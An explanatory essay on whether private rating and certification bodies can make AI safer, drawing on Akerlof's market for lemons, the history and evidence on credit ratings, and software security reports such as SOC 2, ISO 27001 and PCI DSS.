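# Private rating and certification bodies as market mechanisms for AI safety

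## What ratings and certificates are, and why they might make AI safer

Private rating and certification bodies examine products and companies for people who cannot do so themselves, and issue a verdict. Lenders look up a company's credit rating from an agency such as Moody's, in business since 1909, before they buy its bonds. Companies ask software vendors for a security certificate before they hand over their customers' data. In recent years researchers, governments and start-ups have proposed similar verdicts for artificial intelligence, and a few firms already sell them. AIUC-1, for example, is an insurance-linked certificate for AI agents, which are AI systems that can use software tools to take actions as well as produce text. Some researchers also want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable models.

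Supporters of rating and certification schemes hope that information can achieve some of what regulation does. If customers, insurers and investors could tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, they would pay more for the safe one, and developers would have a commercial reason to build it. This claim is as much economic as technical, and economists have had a model for it since 1970.

### The vocabulary

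An *assessor* is an organisation, separate from the developer and its customers, that examines an AI system or company and issues a verdict. The verdict can take several forms, which people often confuse.

A *rating* is a judgment expressed on a scale, such as the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. A restaurant with a B may stay open, but diners can see that it did worse than one with an A.

*Certification* is pass or fail. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A safety mark on a toaster shows that it met a written standard, but doesn't show whether it passed easily or barely.

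An *audit* is the checking that comes before a verdict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary for this field, defines it as gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit starts. For example, an accountant audits a shop's stockroom by counting the tins and comparing the count with the books.

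An *attestation* is an auditor's signed opinion on whether a company's description of its own controls is fair. Suppose a payroll firm writes down how it keeps salaries confidential, and an auditor looks into it and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The opinion concerns the firm's account of itself, so a customer still has to judge whether those precautions are enough. (Standards bodies use the word more widely, for any statement that something meets its requirements, which makes certification one kind of attestation.)

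*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, as when a national body vets the laboratory that tested the toaster. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation calls this "checking the checkers" in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Accreditation for AI is still limited. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, was issuing the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS is now developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

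In the official vocabulary, a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is not a third party, even if the consultant works for a separate firm. ISO/IEC also notes that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself give the buyer any legal claim if the product turns out badly.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave the standard explanation of why anyone would pay for such a verdict, with used cars as the example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the Nobel prize Akerlof shared, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

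Suppose the sellers are AI vendors instead of car owners. Half sell a safe product, which is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply. The other half sell an unsafe one, which is worth 40 and costs 20. There are enough buyers for every vendor, and they pay what they expect a product to be worth. If buyers could tell the products apart, every sale would produce a gain of 20. Because they can't, they offer 70, the average value of the two products. Safe vendors would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realize that only unsafe products remain, and the price falls to 40. Safe products then go unsold, even though they are worth more to buyers than they cost to supply.

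Economists call this *adverse selection*, the tendency of worse sellers to stay in a market, or to seek a label, when buyers cannot tell them from better ones. The term comes from insurance, and Akerlof applied it to medical cover for people over 65. When the insurer raises the premium, healthier customers drop out, the average customer costs more to insure, and the higher premium may still not cover the claims.

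Akerlof's own model is more extreme than the two-product version. Car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at 0.75*p*. That is less than *p*, so no cars sell at any price.

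Suppose an assessor now offers the AI vendors a certificate that costs 10 and is never wrong. A certified product is worth 100 and costs a safe vendor 90 in total, so the safe vendors return to the market. The market had lost 20 on each safe product. The certificate recovers 10 of that, and the other 10 covers the cost of assessment.

If half of the unsafe vendors also pass, 50 safe vendors and 25 unsafe ones out of 100 hold the certificate, and the average certified product is worth (50 × 100 + 25 × 40) / 75 = 80. Safe vendors still need 90, so they leave again. At a price of 80, a certificate would raise an unsafe vendor's profit from 20 to 50 after the fee, which gives unsafe vendors a strong reason to apply.

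If a share *f* of unsafe vendors gets certified, the average certified product is worth (100 + 40*f*) / (1 + *f*), which is 90 or above only if *f* is at most one in five. Even a certificate that caught three-quarters of the unsafe products would let too many through. The exact threshold comes from invented numbers, but in general an assessor can destroy the value of its own certificate without any corruption, just by being wrong often enough.

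Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and the licences and diplomas that certify skilled workers. The article also gives two warnings that apply to AI assessors. A certifying body has to be credible, or its certificates don't help the people who hold them. The private institutions that arise to fix such a market also tend to be large, so they can gather power "with ill consequences of their own".

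AI looks like a harder case than used cars, because a car's owner learns its quality after a few months of driving. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of quality that customers cannot easily see. *Credence attributes*, such as whether a system is biased or safe against rare threats, can be discovered only through many observations or at great cost. *Potemkin attributes* cannot be seen from outside at all, because they concern what happened inside the company, such as how thoroughly the developer tested a model before release. An organised third party can collect data on credence attributes and ask for inside access to examine Potemkin attributes, neither of which a single customer can usually do.

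### Five conditions

The certificate in the example worked because several things were assumed to be true. More would have to be true for it to make AI safer. The case for private assessors depends on five conditions.

Ratings and certificates need *demand* from someone who has money at stake, cannot see how safe a system is, and would act on an assessor's verdict. Customers with their own testing teams have less need for an assessor, and customers who don't care about safety have none. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a June 2026 statement from the British technology trade body techUK, investors now require assurance evidence, insurers consider it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK leads the industry advisory group of a government-backed consortium on AI assurance, so this is an interested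 party's impression of the market and weaker evidence than a survey or sales figures would be.

*Measurement* means that the assessor can gauge the risk. Cihon and colleagues judged in 2021 that methods for verifying safety, security and fairness were still being developed. In 2025 the UK government wrote much the same about the technical standards.

*Honesty* means that the assessor reports what it finds. The obvious threat to it is money from the company being assessed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records that participants suggested insurers and Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, as possible models, but cautioned that one organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Dishonest and incompetent assessors look the same to a buyer, since both let unsafe products through, but the two problems have different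 remedies, which is a reason to treat honesty and competence as separate conditions.

The fourth condition, *response*, is that making a system safer must be the cheapest way to get a better verdict. In the lemons example, the certificate separates safe vendors from unsafe ones but doesn't make any of them safer. An unsafe vendor would have to spend 60 more on its product and 10 on the certificate to raise its price by only 60, so it does better by staying unsafe. A larger price gap or a cheaper route to safety would change that. A cheaper route to the certificate alone would also change the vendor's behavior, but without making its product safer, because a vendor that can pass by writing policies nobody follows will do so.

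Some evidence links certification to better conduct. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the relevant practices in place and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and cleaner companies may simply be more likely to seek certification.

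The last requirement is *coverage*, which means that the people who use the verdict must care about the harms that matter. Suppose every unsafe product also does 30 of damage to bystanders. This is an *external harm*, one that falls on neither the seller nor the buyer. The buyer still values the unsafe product at 40 and the vendor still earns 20, so even a perfectly accurate certificate leaves all 50 unsafe vendors in business. This is a serious gap for AI because many of the harms people fear most, such as the damage from a large cyberattack that AI helped carry out, would fall mostly on strangers.

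Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification programmes fail, and these correspond fairly well to the conditions. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate doesn't match what the company does, which is a failure of measurement or honesty. In "means-ends decoupling", the company meets the criteria but the criteria don't serve the goal, which is closer to a failure of response or coverage.

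A scheme without demand does little harm because it attracts no customers. But if demand is high and measurement is poor, the scheme could be worse than nothing, because people would rely on AI systems they would otherwise have treated with caution.

### Who makes the case

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the most general version of the argument. They describe four ways commercial pressure could govern AI: insurance, auditing (usually followed by certification), procurement standards that large customers impose on suppliers, and investors' due diligence. Because all four need comparable information, they propose standard disclosures by developers on matters such as adversarial testing and the computing power devoted to safety work. They predict a "virtuous cycle" in which a developer that lowers its risk attracts capital and wins contracts, and its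 competitors follow. Without common measures, they expect "safety washing", or exaggerated safety claims similar to greenwashing.

Tomei and colleagues use Zoom as their example of auditing. After criticism of its encryption in 2020, the video-call company hired outside security firms and then strengthened the encryption. But Zoom was already facing bad publicity during a surge in use, so it is hard to know how much the audits added. Tomei and colleagues say they do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society, and they want these mechanisms to work alongside regulation.

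Tomei and colleagues are less careful about adoption. They state several times that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to companies' use of AI, so reducing it will also unlock growth. Their sources for this are mostly publications by KPMG, Deloitte and McKinsey, consultancies that sell advice on AI, along with a doctoral thesis on healthcare and a journal article on herd behaviour among firms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports a survey in which over a fifth of organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. A safety certificate would settle only part of that legal uncertainty.

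People who sell scores make the same claim with more confidence. William Cox, a partner at All Scorings, argues in IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) that AI needs ratings like those Moody's gave railway bonds, and that adoption slows without trusted indicators. Yet the same article reports that generative AI reached 39% adoption in two years, where the internet took five. Those figures don't fit the claim about AI in general, though uncertainty may well delay particular uses, such as those in hospitals or banks.

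### More AI and safer AI

Much of this literature does not separate two aims, increasing the use of AI and reducing the harm it does, although either can be achieved without the other. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation addressed both in 2021. It said that organisations may avoid systems that would serve them well, or may cause harm by adopting systems without knowing whether they are trustworthy. It called the goal "justified trust". A good assessor ought to increase the use of some systems and reduce the use of others, so total use could rise or fall. By 2025, the foreword to the UK government's roadmap was treating confidence, adoption, growth and responsible use more or less as goals that go together.

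In the lemons example, buyers buy 50 unsafe products before the accurate certificate, and 50 unsafe and 50 safe ones afterwards. Buyers are better off and the average product is safer, but bystanders suffer as much damage as before. With different numbers, they could suffer more. If certification halved the damage per use but the confidence it created tripled use, total damage would rise by half.

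The same slippage appears in the formula with which Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return to the investor, σ(X) the spread of possible returns, and λ the investor's dislike of risk. An expected return of 100, a spread of 50 and a λ of 0.8 give a value of 60. In their model, poor information can raise λ. If better disclosure lowers it to 0.4, the value rises to 80 and the investment looks much more attractive, even though the AI system hasn't changed. They also allow for the opposite case, in which poor information makes investors reckless and disclosure would make them more cautious. They acknowledge that E(X) includes harm to outsiders only if someone deliberately adds it.

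Some ratings are openly designed to assess how ready companies are to adopt AI. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes the AIQ Score, which grades companies from 0 to 200 on 250 data points, including some on oversight and technical robustness. Its makers compare it to a credit rating. But Chase Malackowski, who developed the method, said the aim was to grade how well a firm positions itself "to be ready to adopt AI as it changes". That may be useful to know about a law firm or an insurer, but a high score would not mean that the AI models the firm uses are safe.

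*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two aims in the opposite way. Each of 330 participants faced thirty small decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", about 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an imperfect accuracy label, on which every good system and one in three lemons scored high.

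The label changed which systems people chose but made no significant difference to how often they used AI. With three lemons in the pool of ten, people who saw the label got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The label's error rate was the same throughout, but seven in eight high-scoring systems were good in the pool with three lemons, compared with one in four in the pool with nine. So the value of a certificate depends on who applies for it as well as on how well the assessor does its job.

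Another thirty participants saw full information about the pool with nine lemons, so they could always find the one good system. They used AI more than people who saw no information, but handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, which substantially reduced their earnings. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. If that carries over to real markets, accurate verdicts would improve people's choices among AI systems more reliably than they would increase adoption. The experiment cannot show whether developers would respond by building safer systems, because its AI systems were fixed in advance and it had no sellers.

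## How credit ratings create confidence among lenders

People who sell AI scores often compare them to credit ratings. Credit ratings have been in use for more than a century, and economists have had a few good chances to study why lenders act on them. Lenders may act on a rating because they learn something about the borrower from it, or because a rule requires them to. Both reasons turn out to matter, but an AI assessor could probably rely on only one of them at the start.

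### How an agency arrives at a grade

A company that borrows from the public usually sells bonds, which are promises to pay interest for some years and then return the money. Buyers mainly worry that the company will default, or stop paying. Moody's, in *Credit ratings*, defines credit risk as the risk that a borrower may not meet its contractual obligations as they come due, together with the loss lenders would suffer if it didn't. Because this includes the loss, two bonds from the same company can have different grades, for instance when one is secured by a factory and the other is unsecured.

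An analyst at the agency starts with the company's accounts and often also gets forecasts and other unpublished material from its managers. The analyst applies the agency's published method, which might compare debts with yearly earnings, and proposes a rating. A committee of colleagues then discusses the proposal and votes on it, so an analyst who has grown close to a company does not decide alone. The company normally sees the result before publication and can correct factual errors. Moody's separates its analysts from the staff who handle commercial relationships with borrowers.

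The Moody's scale runs from Aaa through Aa, A and Baa down to C, which usually means the borrower is in default and lenders have little hope of recovering their money. Most grades have three steps, so A1 is a little better than A2. Bonds rated Baa3 or above are *investment grade*, and everything lower is speculative, or "junk". The other two large agencies, S&P and Fitch, use much the same scale with slightly different letters.

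A bond may run for thirty years, so the agency keeps monitoring the borrower after publishing the grade. It can later raise or lower the grade, or put it on a watchlist, which is a public notice that a review is under way. Hirsch and Bannier (2008), in *The Economics of Rating Watchlists*, asked whether watchlists had led agencies to monitor borrowers as well as grade them. Using Moody's rating history from 1982 to 2004, they found that rating actions had become more informative to investors.

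Moody's describes its ratings as opinions about *relative* credit risk, so they rank borrowers but do not give a probability of default. Suppose that in a good year 2 in 1,000 companies rated Baa default, and 10 in 1,000 of those rated Ba, one grade lower. In a recession the figures might be 6 and 30. The ranking would be right in both years, even though the default rates tripled. A lender who needs a probability has to estimate it from past defaults and a view of the economy.

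The agencies publish the records that make such estimates possible. For all the companies that held a given grade at the start of a year, they count how many defaulted within one, five or ten years. If Baa companies defaulted more often than lower-rated Ba companies over a long period, anyone could see that the analysts had the order wrong. Individual misses are public too. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*, a critique of the agencies from an American free-market think tank, points out that Enron and WorldCom held investment-grade ratings until shortly before they went bankrupt.

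Lenders need many cases to tell whether a grading method is bad, because some well-graded borrowers will default under any method. Suppose lenders believe that companies with a certain grade have a 2% chance of default each year, but the true chance is 4%. With 50 companies in the grade, there is still a 13% chance that none defaults in a given year, which would leave lenders with no sign of the error. With 1,000 companies, they would expect about 20 defaults and see about 40. Defaults cluster in recessions, so lenders would need to follow even 1,000 companies through good years and bad before they could judge the grades with much confidence.

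### What a better grade is worth

Lenders have a strong reason to care about these differences, and so do borrowers. Take a company with a 2% chance of default each year, whose lenders would lose 60% of their money if it defaulted. The loss they should expect each year is

2% × 60% = 1.2%

Lenders need about 1.2 percentage points of interest above what a perfectly safe borrower would pay, just to break even. (If the safe rate is 4%, the exact figure is nearer 1.26 points, because lenders also lose some of the interest when a borrower defaults.) On a billion-dollar bond, 1.2 points come to $12 million a year. Halving the chance of default to 1% would halve the extra interest, saving the company $6 million every year until it repays the bond. Lenders usually want more than the break-even rate, since defaults tend to come when their other investments are also doing badly.

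The company gets the saving only if lenders can see that it is safer. Suppose half of the companies in a market have a 1% chance of default and half have a 3% chance. If lenders can't tell them apart, they charge every company for the average risk of 2%. On a billion-dollar bond, each safer company then pays $6 million a year too much and each riskier one pays $6 million a year too little. That price may drive some of the safer companies away, as in the market for lemons.

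A safer company could therefore gain a lot from a grade that lenders trusted. Lenders would also have a reason to read it, because the $12 million covers losses that they would bear.

### From a book for investors to an official rule

John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate bonds in April 1909, in a book that covered railroads, the largest borrowers of the day. He sold the book to investors and did not charge the railroads, and no law at the time mentioned his grades.

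In the 1930s, American bank regulators began to use ratings in their own rules. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. A bank could no longer buy these bonds even if it judged them safe. The use of private verdicts in laws or official rules is called *regulatory reliance*. It makes the verdicts valuable whether or not they are accurate.

Around 1970 the agencies started charging the companies they rated instead of the investors who read the ratings. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share rating manuals instead of each buying one. This arrangement, called *issuer-pays*, gives an agency a reason to please the companies it rates, and many economists think it distorted ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

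In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gave certain rating agencies official status. The SEC required brokers to keep enough capital to absorb losses on the bonds they held, but let them keep less against highly rated bonds. It had to specify whose ratings counted, so it created a new category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The first members were Moody's, S&P and Fitch. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of how the category emerged between 1971 and 1975, notes that scholars have attributed the agencies' power to this privileged status.

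### Information or a licence

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argues that a AAA bond rating differs from a Michelin star, a safety mark on a blender or a film critic's "two thumbs up" because of the law. A bank or an insurer may need a good rating before it can buy a bond, or may have to hold more capital without one, whereas nobody needs a critic's permission to see a film. On this view, a rating agency sells "regulatory licenses", the right to satisfy a legal requirement, and its ratings would stay valuable even if they contained nothing that lenders didn't already know.

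Some evidence suggested that credit ratings contained little new information. A few published financial figures can predict about two-thirds of ratings, and several early studies found that bond and share prices moved before a rating changed, not after. Others argue that lenders follow ratings because they learn from them. If so, a new assessor in another field could gain influence by being informative. But if Partnoy is right that lenders follow ratings because regulations rely on them, the new assessor would need regulations that rely on its assessments.

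The two explanations are usually hard to separate, because a downgraded company has usually had bad news and prices may be reacting to that. But on April 26, 1982, Moody's divided its broad grades into the finer steps it uses today. *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) describes this as the first refinement in the agency's 73 years of rating. A bond rated A became an A1, A2 or A3, although nothing had happened to its issuer.

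Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, treated Moody's decision to change all its bond grades at once, without warning, as an experiment. They compared bonds whose new grade was better than investors had expected with bonds whose new grade was worse. When the grade was better than expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell. The reverse happened when the grade was worse. The value of the company as a whole did not change.

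The result depends on who bears the risk. Suppose a company will be worth either 130 or 70 next year, both equally likely, and owes its lenders 80. The lenders will get 80 in the good case and 70 in the bad one, or 75 on average. The shareholders will get what is left, either 50 or nothing, or 25 on average. Now suppose investors learn that the company is steadier than they thought and will be worth either 110 or 90, again equally likely. The lenders will get 80 in both cases, and the shareholders will get 30 or 10, or 20 on average. The company's average value is still 100, but 5 of it has moved from the shareholders to the lenders.

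Kliger and Sarig found further support in the prices of share options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Options are worth more when traders expect large swings. After better-than-expected ratings, option prices implied smaller swings in the company's shares, and after worse-than-expected ratings they implied larger ones. Traders seem to have changed their minds about how risky the companies were. Liu and colleagues also found a significant change in the yields of bonds that Moody's had moved to the lower steps. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it goes up when the price goes down.)

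Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, followed the companies for longer. Borrowing costs fell for companies that received a better grade in the refinement, relative to those that received a worse one. The better-graded companies then issued more debt, relied on it more heavily compared with shares, invested more, accumulated less cash and grew faster. Investors had partly anticipated the new grades, judging by earlier yields, but borrowing costs still moved further once Moody's announced them. So a finer scale was enough to affect which companies expanded, without new rules or any change in the borrowers.

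Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) object in *The Value of Ratings* that studies of this kind cannot show why the grades mattered. By 1982, regulations and investment funds' own rules had depended on ratings for decades. A bond that went from Baa to Baa3 was now visibly one step above junk. An insurer that expected trouble with its regulator if the bond fell to junk would pay less for it, even if it thought Moody's analysts had no useful information.

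The objection is a good one for bond prices and borrowing costs, which make up most of Tang's results, but it fits the share prices less well. If a better grade only attracted more regulated buyers, the company could borrow more cheaply in future and its shareholders should have gained, but they lost. Regulation may well have driven part of the rise in bond prices in 1982, but it is hard to see how it could also have caused the shareholders' losses.

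Bernstein and colleagues studied Moody's first grades, from 1909, which allow a cleaner test because no regulation or investment rule mentioned them. They used each bond's yield to estimate how investors already rated it, then looked for bonds that Moody's graded lower. The yields on these bonds then rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points compared with other bonds of the same grade. The effect is modest, about 3% to 5% of the average yield at the time, but on a billion-dollar bond it would be worth $1.4 million to $2.6 million a year.

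Bernstein and colleagues also examined the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a bond. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, so it is a rough measure of the lemons problem. Moody mostly rated railroads that investors already knew and liked, so simply comparing rated and unrated bonds would be misleading. But he rated all the bonds of each such railroad, including poor ones it had taken over with smaller lines. Bernstein and colleagues used these bonds to isolate the effect of being rated, and found that a rating narrowed the gap substantially.

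This is surprising because Moody had almost no private information to reveal. He and his competitors had been selling manuals full of railroad accounts for years, and Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce his grades from such data. They suggest that the letter grades themselves helped, because less expert investors could use them without working through the accounts. Within months, newspapers were printing tables that compared the yields of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades on that basis. A disappointing grade had little effect on companies with elite bankers on their boards, whose reputation already reassured investors.

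This is encouraging for new kinds of rating, but Bernstein and colleagues caution that an assessor can move a market and still turn out to be wrong. The 1909 evidence shows that investors listened to Moody, but it does not establish that his ratings were accurate.

A change of definition in 2005 was almost the reverse of that test. The investment bank Lehman Brothers ran widely used bond indexes, and combined the agencies' grades to decide which bonds counted as investment grade. That year it began including Fitch's ratings. Some bonds on which the agencies disagreed became investment grade overnight because Fitch had rated them favourably. Fitch's ratings were already public, so investors learned nothing new about the bonds. Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2012), in *Bond Ratings Matter*, found that these bonds nevertheless had unusual returns and trading, whether or not they entered the index.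 Many investors evidently cared about the category itself. The rule was Lehman's, so a private body as well as a government can create a licence, if enough buyers adopt its definitions.

Ratings probably gained influence first because investors trusted them, and this trust then led regulators to rely on them too. Bernstein and colleagues argue that regulators adopted ratings because investors already trusted them. But once regulations depend on ratings, the ratings can become less reliable. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares companies that received the same grade before and after the SEC's action in 1975, which made regulated investors more dependent on the chosen agencies and kept competitors out. Companies rated after the change were more likely to default. Those that started at Baa were 19% more likely to drop to speculative grade than Baa companies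 had been before.

The agencies later became stricter with ordinary companies. A company rated AAA in 1985 would have qualified only for AA- by 2009 with the same finances. So official reliance on ratings doesn't always produce generous grades, but it weakens one of the penalties for inaccurate grades, the loss of customers, because customers who need a rating to comply with a rule cannot easily stop using it.

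Lenders also lose some of their ability to notice mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence that modern financial institutions do little research of their own on highly rated bonds. When the SEC asked in 2008 whether to remove ratings from its rules, 79% of the investors, issuers and others who responded opposed it. Congress ordered their removal anyway in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and Reason Foundation complains that the removal is still incomplete.

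### Why credit was a good subject for ratings

Moody could succeed with public data and a simple scale partly because he chose to grade the risk of default. A bond contract fixes what the company owes and when, so there is seldom much argument about whether it has paid. Thousands of companies borrow, enough of them fail for analysts to learn from, and lenders find out quickly when a payment doesn't arrive. These features largely meet the measurement condition. They also help keep agencies honest, because an agency that rates its clients too generously will have highly rated bonds that defaulted in its own records.

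Bond prices provide another check on rating agencies. Thousands of investors put money behind their own estimates of the same risk every day, and Bernstein and colleagues could identify surprises in Moody's ratings only because bond yields already reflected those estimates. In a field without such prices, an assessor's mistakes would be harder to detect, at least until something went wrong.

The people who use credit ratings lose money when a borrower defaults, so they have a reason to want ratings, and the ratings cover much of the harm that defaults cause. They don't cover all of it, since many people who had never bought a bond lost their jobs after 2008. Still, the harm that a credit rating measures falls mainly on its users.

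The same agencies now rate the debts of AI companies, but these ratings assess the companies' ability to repay, not the safety of their AI. *Rating agencies vs AI*, a 2026 opinion piece from the financial news service GlobalCapital, reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's satellite and AI company, sought $20 billion from the bond market with ratings of Baa1 from Moody's, BBB+ from S&P and BBB from Fitch. All three are in the lowest band of investment grade. The company was making losses, but it had $94 billion in cash against $66 billion of liabilities. The piece also cites a *Financial Times* report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once their shares were listed. It argues that the agencies should ask whether these companies will generate enough cash to repay what they borrow.

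A credit rating estimates whether a borrower will repay, which is what a lender needs to know. The danger of a company's models affects the rating only as far as it threatens repayment, for example through lawsuits or a government ban. A developer with enough cash could do a great deal of damage to other people and still pay its bondholders on time. A developer that delayed a profitable model for another six months of testing would earn less, so its credit rating might well fall.

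## How security certificates create confidence among buyers of software

Companies that buy software, like lenders, have trouble judging the risk they are taking. A manufacturer that outsources its payroll gives the vendor its employees' salaries and bank details, but can't see how well the vendor protects them. Unlike a lender, it can't consult a century of default records, and a breach may go unnoticed for months. Many customers therefore ask the vendor for evidence of its security, which in the United States is usually a SOC 2 report.

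### What a SOC 2 report contains

A young payroll vendor's largest prospective customer might refuse to sign a contract until the vendor has a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. Its vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, and that only a licensed accountant can sign the report.

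The vendor first decides which of its systems the report will cover. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add any of four other categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor's managers then describe the system and its *controls*, the precautions that protect it, and sign a statement that the description is fair. An accounting firm that the vendor chooses and pays examines the description and the controls.

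In a *Type I* report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a *Type II* report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Most customers who ask for SOC 2 mean Type II, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 Type II For Law Firms*.

One control might require the vendor to cancel a departing employee's passwords within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor would check that the vendor had a sensible procedure for this. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and look up when each lost access. Samples of this size are better at catching frequent failures than occasional ones. If the vendor forgets 5% of departing employees, there is still a 28% chance that the sample will include none of them.

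The report contains the auditor's opinion, the managers' statement and the description of the system. A Type II report also lists each control with the auditor's tests and their results. This list can be long. For Amazon's cloud business, for example, the auditor evaluated 92 controls (Schoenfeld, 2024, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*). Failed tests appear as exceptions, but the auditor can still give a favourable opinion if the system meets the criteria overall. Vendors normally share the report in confidence with customers and serious prospects.

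Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the vendor picks the auditor and also decides which systems the audit covers. This choice of scope limits how much assurance a SOC 2 report gives buyers. A payroll vendor could get a clean report on its main database while leaving out an AI assistant that reads the same salaries. A customer who read the report's system description carefully might notice the gap, but one who only saw a SOC 2 badge on the vendor's website would not.

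Buyers had already misread SAS 70, the predecessor of SOC 2. The AICPA issued it in 1992 for auditors who needed to know whether an outside vendor could cause errors in a client's accounts. It prescribed no controls, so vendors chose which of their own controls the auditor would examine. As Zeltser recounts, vendors advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified" anyway, and customers took this as proof of security. SOC 2 introduced fixed criteria but let vendors choose the scope.

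### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate adds

A vendor can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. It sets requirements for an "information security management system", as Amtivo's *How ISO 27001 Can Help Businesses Respond to Data Breaches* explains. A company has to list its security risks, decide what to do about each one, make people responsible and regularly check its own work. It also records which of the standard's 93 controls it uses and has to justify leaving out the rest.

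A certification body, preferably an accredited one, audits the company before issuing the certificate. It normally returns for a smaller audit every year and a full one every three years.

The certificate is evidence that the vendor has a process for managing security, whereas a Type II report gives test results for particular precautions. The certificate is also much shorter than the report, and customers don't usually see the auditor's findings. Its scope can also be narrow. A certificate for one data centre, for example, is no evidence about the programmers in another building who write the software.

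### Why companies pay for these documents

Schoenfeld found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had SOC audits, which were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees to their accountants. Google's parent company paid $6.2 million in 2018. Auditors need SOC audits too, and Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced says on the law firm Jackson Lewis's podcast *We Get Privacy* that his company hires a competitor to audit it every year.

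Schoenfeld argues that if managers are rational, the benefits must be worth at least the fees. But the benefits could come from saving time, without any improvement in security. Without a report, each customer might send the vendor its own questionnaire every year. If the vendor took eight hours to answer each one and the customer took four hours to check it, 500 customers would require 6,000 hours of work a year. At $300 an hour, Schoenfeld's $900,000 would buy 3,000 hours of auditing. If each customer then spent an hour reading the report, the total would be 3,500 hours.

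The report saves 2,500 hours in this example even if customers learn nothing new about the vendor's security. They probably do learn a little, because an accountant has checked some of the vendor's answers. But a security report can be popular and well worth its price because it saves time, even if it isn't a good measure of risk. An AI certificate could succeed commercially for the same reason.

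### Three other designs

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card numbers. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the council that maintains it. The card networks' contracts require the banks that process card payments to make sure their merchants comply, and the banks put the same requirement in their contracts with merchants. If a merchant loses card numbers, the network can charge the bank, which can pass the cost on to the merchant. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while small ones usually assess themselves with a questionnaire.

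When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, much of the loss falls on the banks that refund cardholders and replace their cards. The shop's contract for accepting cards makes it bear some of that loss, so PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, deals with a harm that the shop might otherwise ignore. The standard works because all card payments pass through a few networks, which can cut off a merchant that refuses to comply. But a shop that meets the standard can still be breached. The American retailer Target met it in September 2013, according to its chief executive, and lost 40 million customers' card details in an attack that began about two months later.

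The British government took a simpler approach in 2014 with Cyber Essentials. It covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside tester also checks the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Since every applicant must meet the same short list of requirements, buyers can tell fairly easily what a certificate means.

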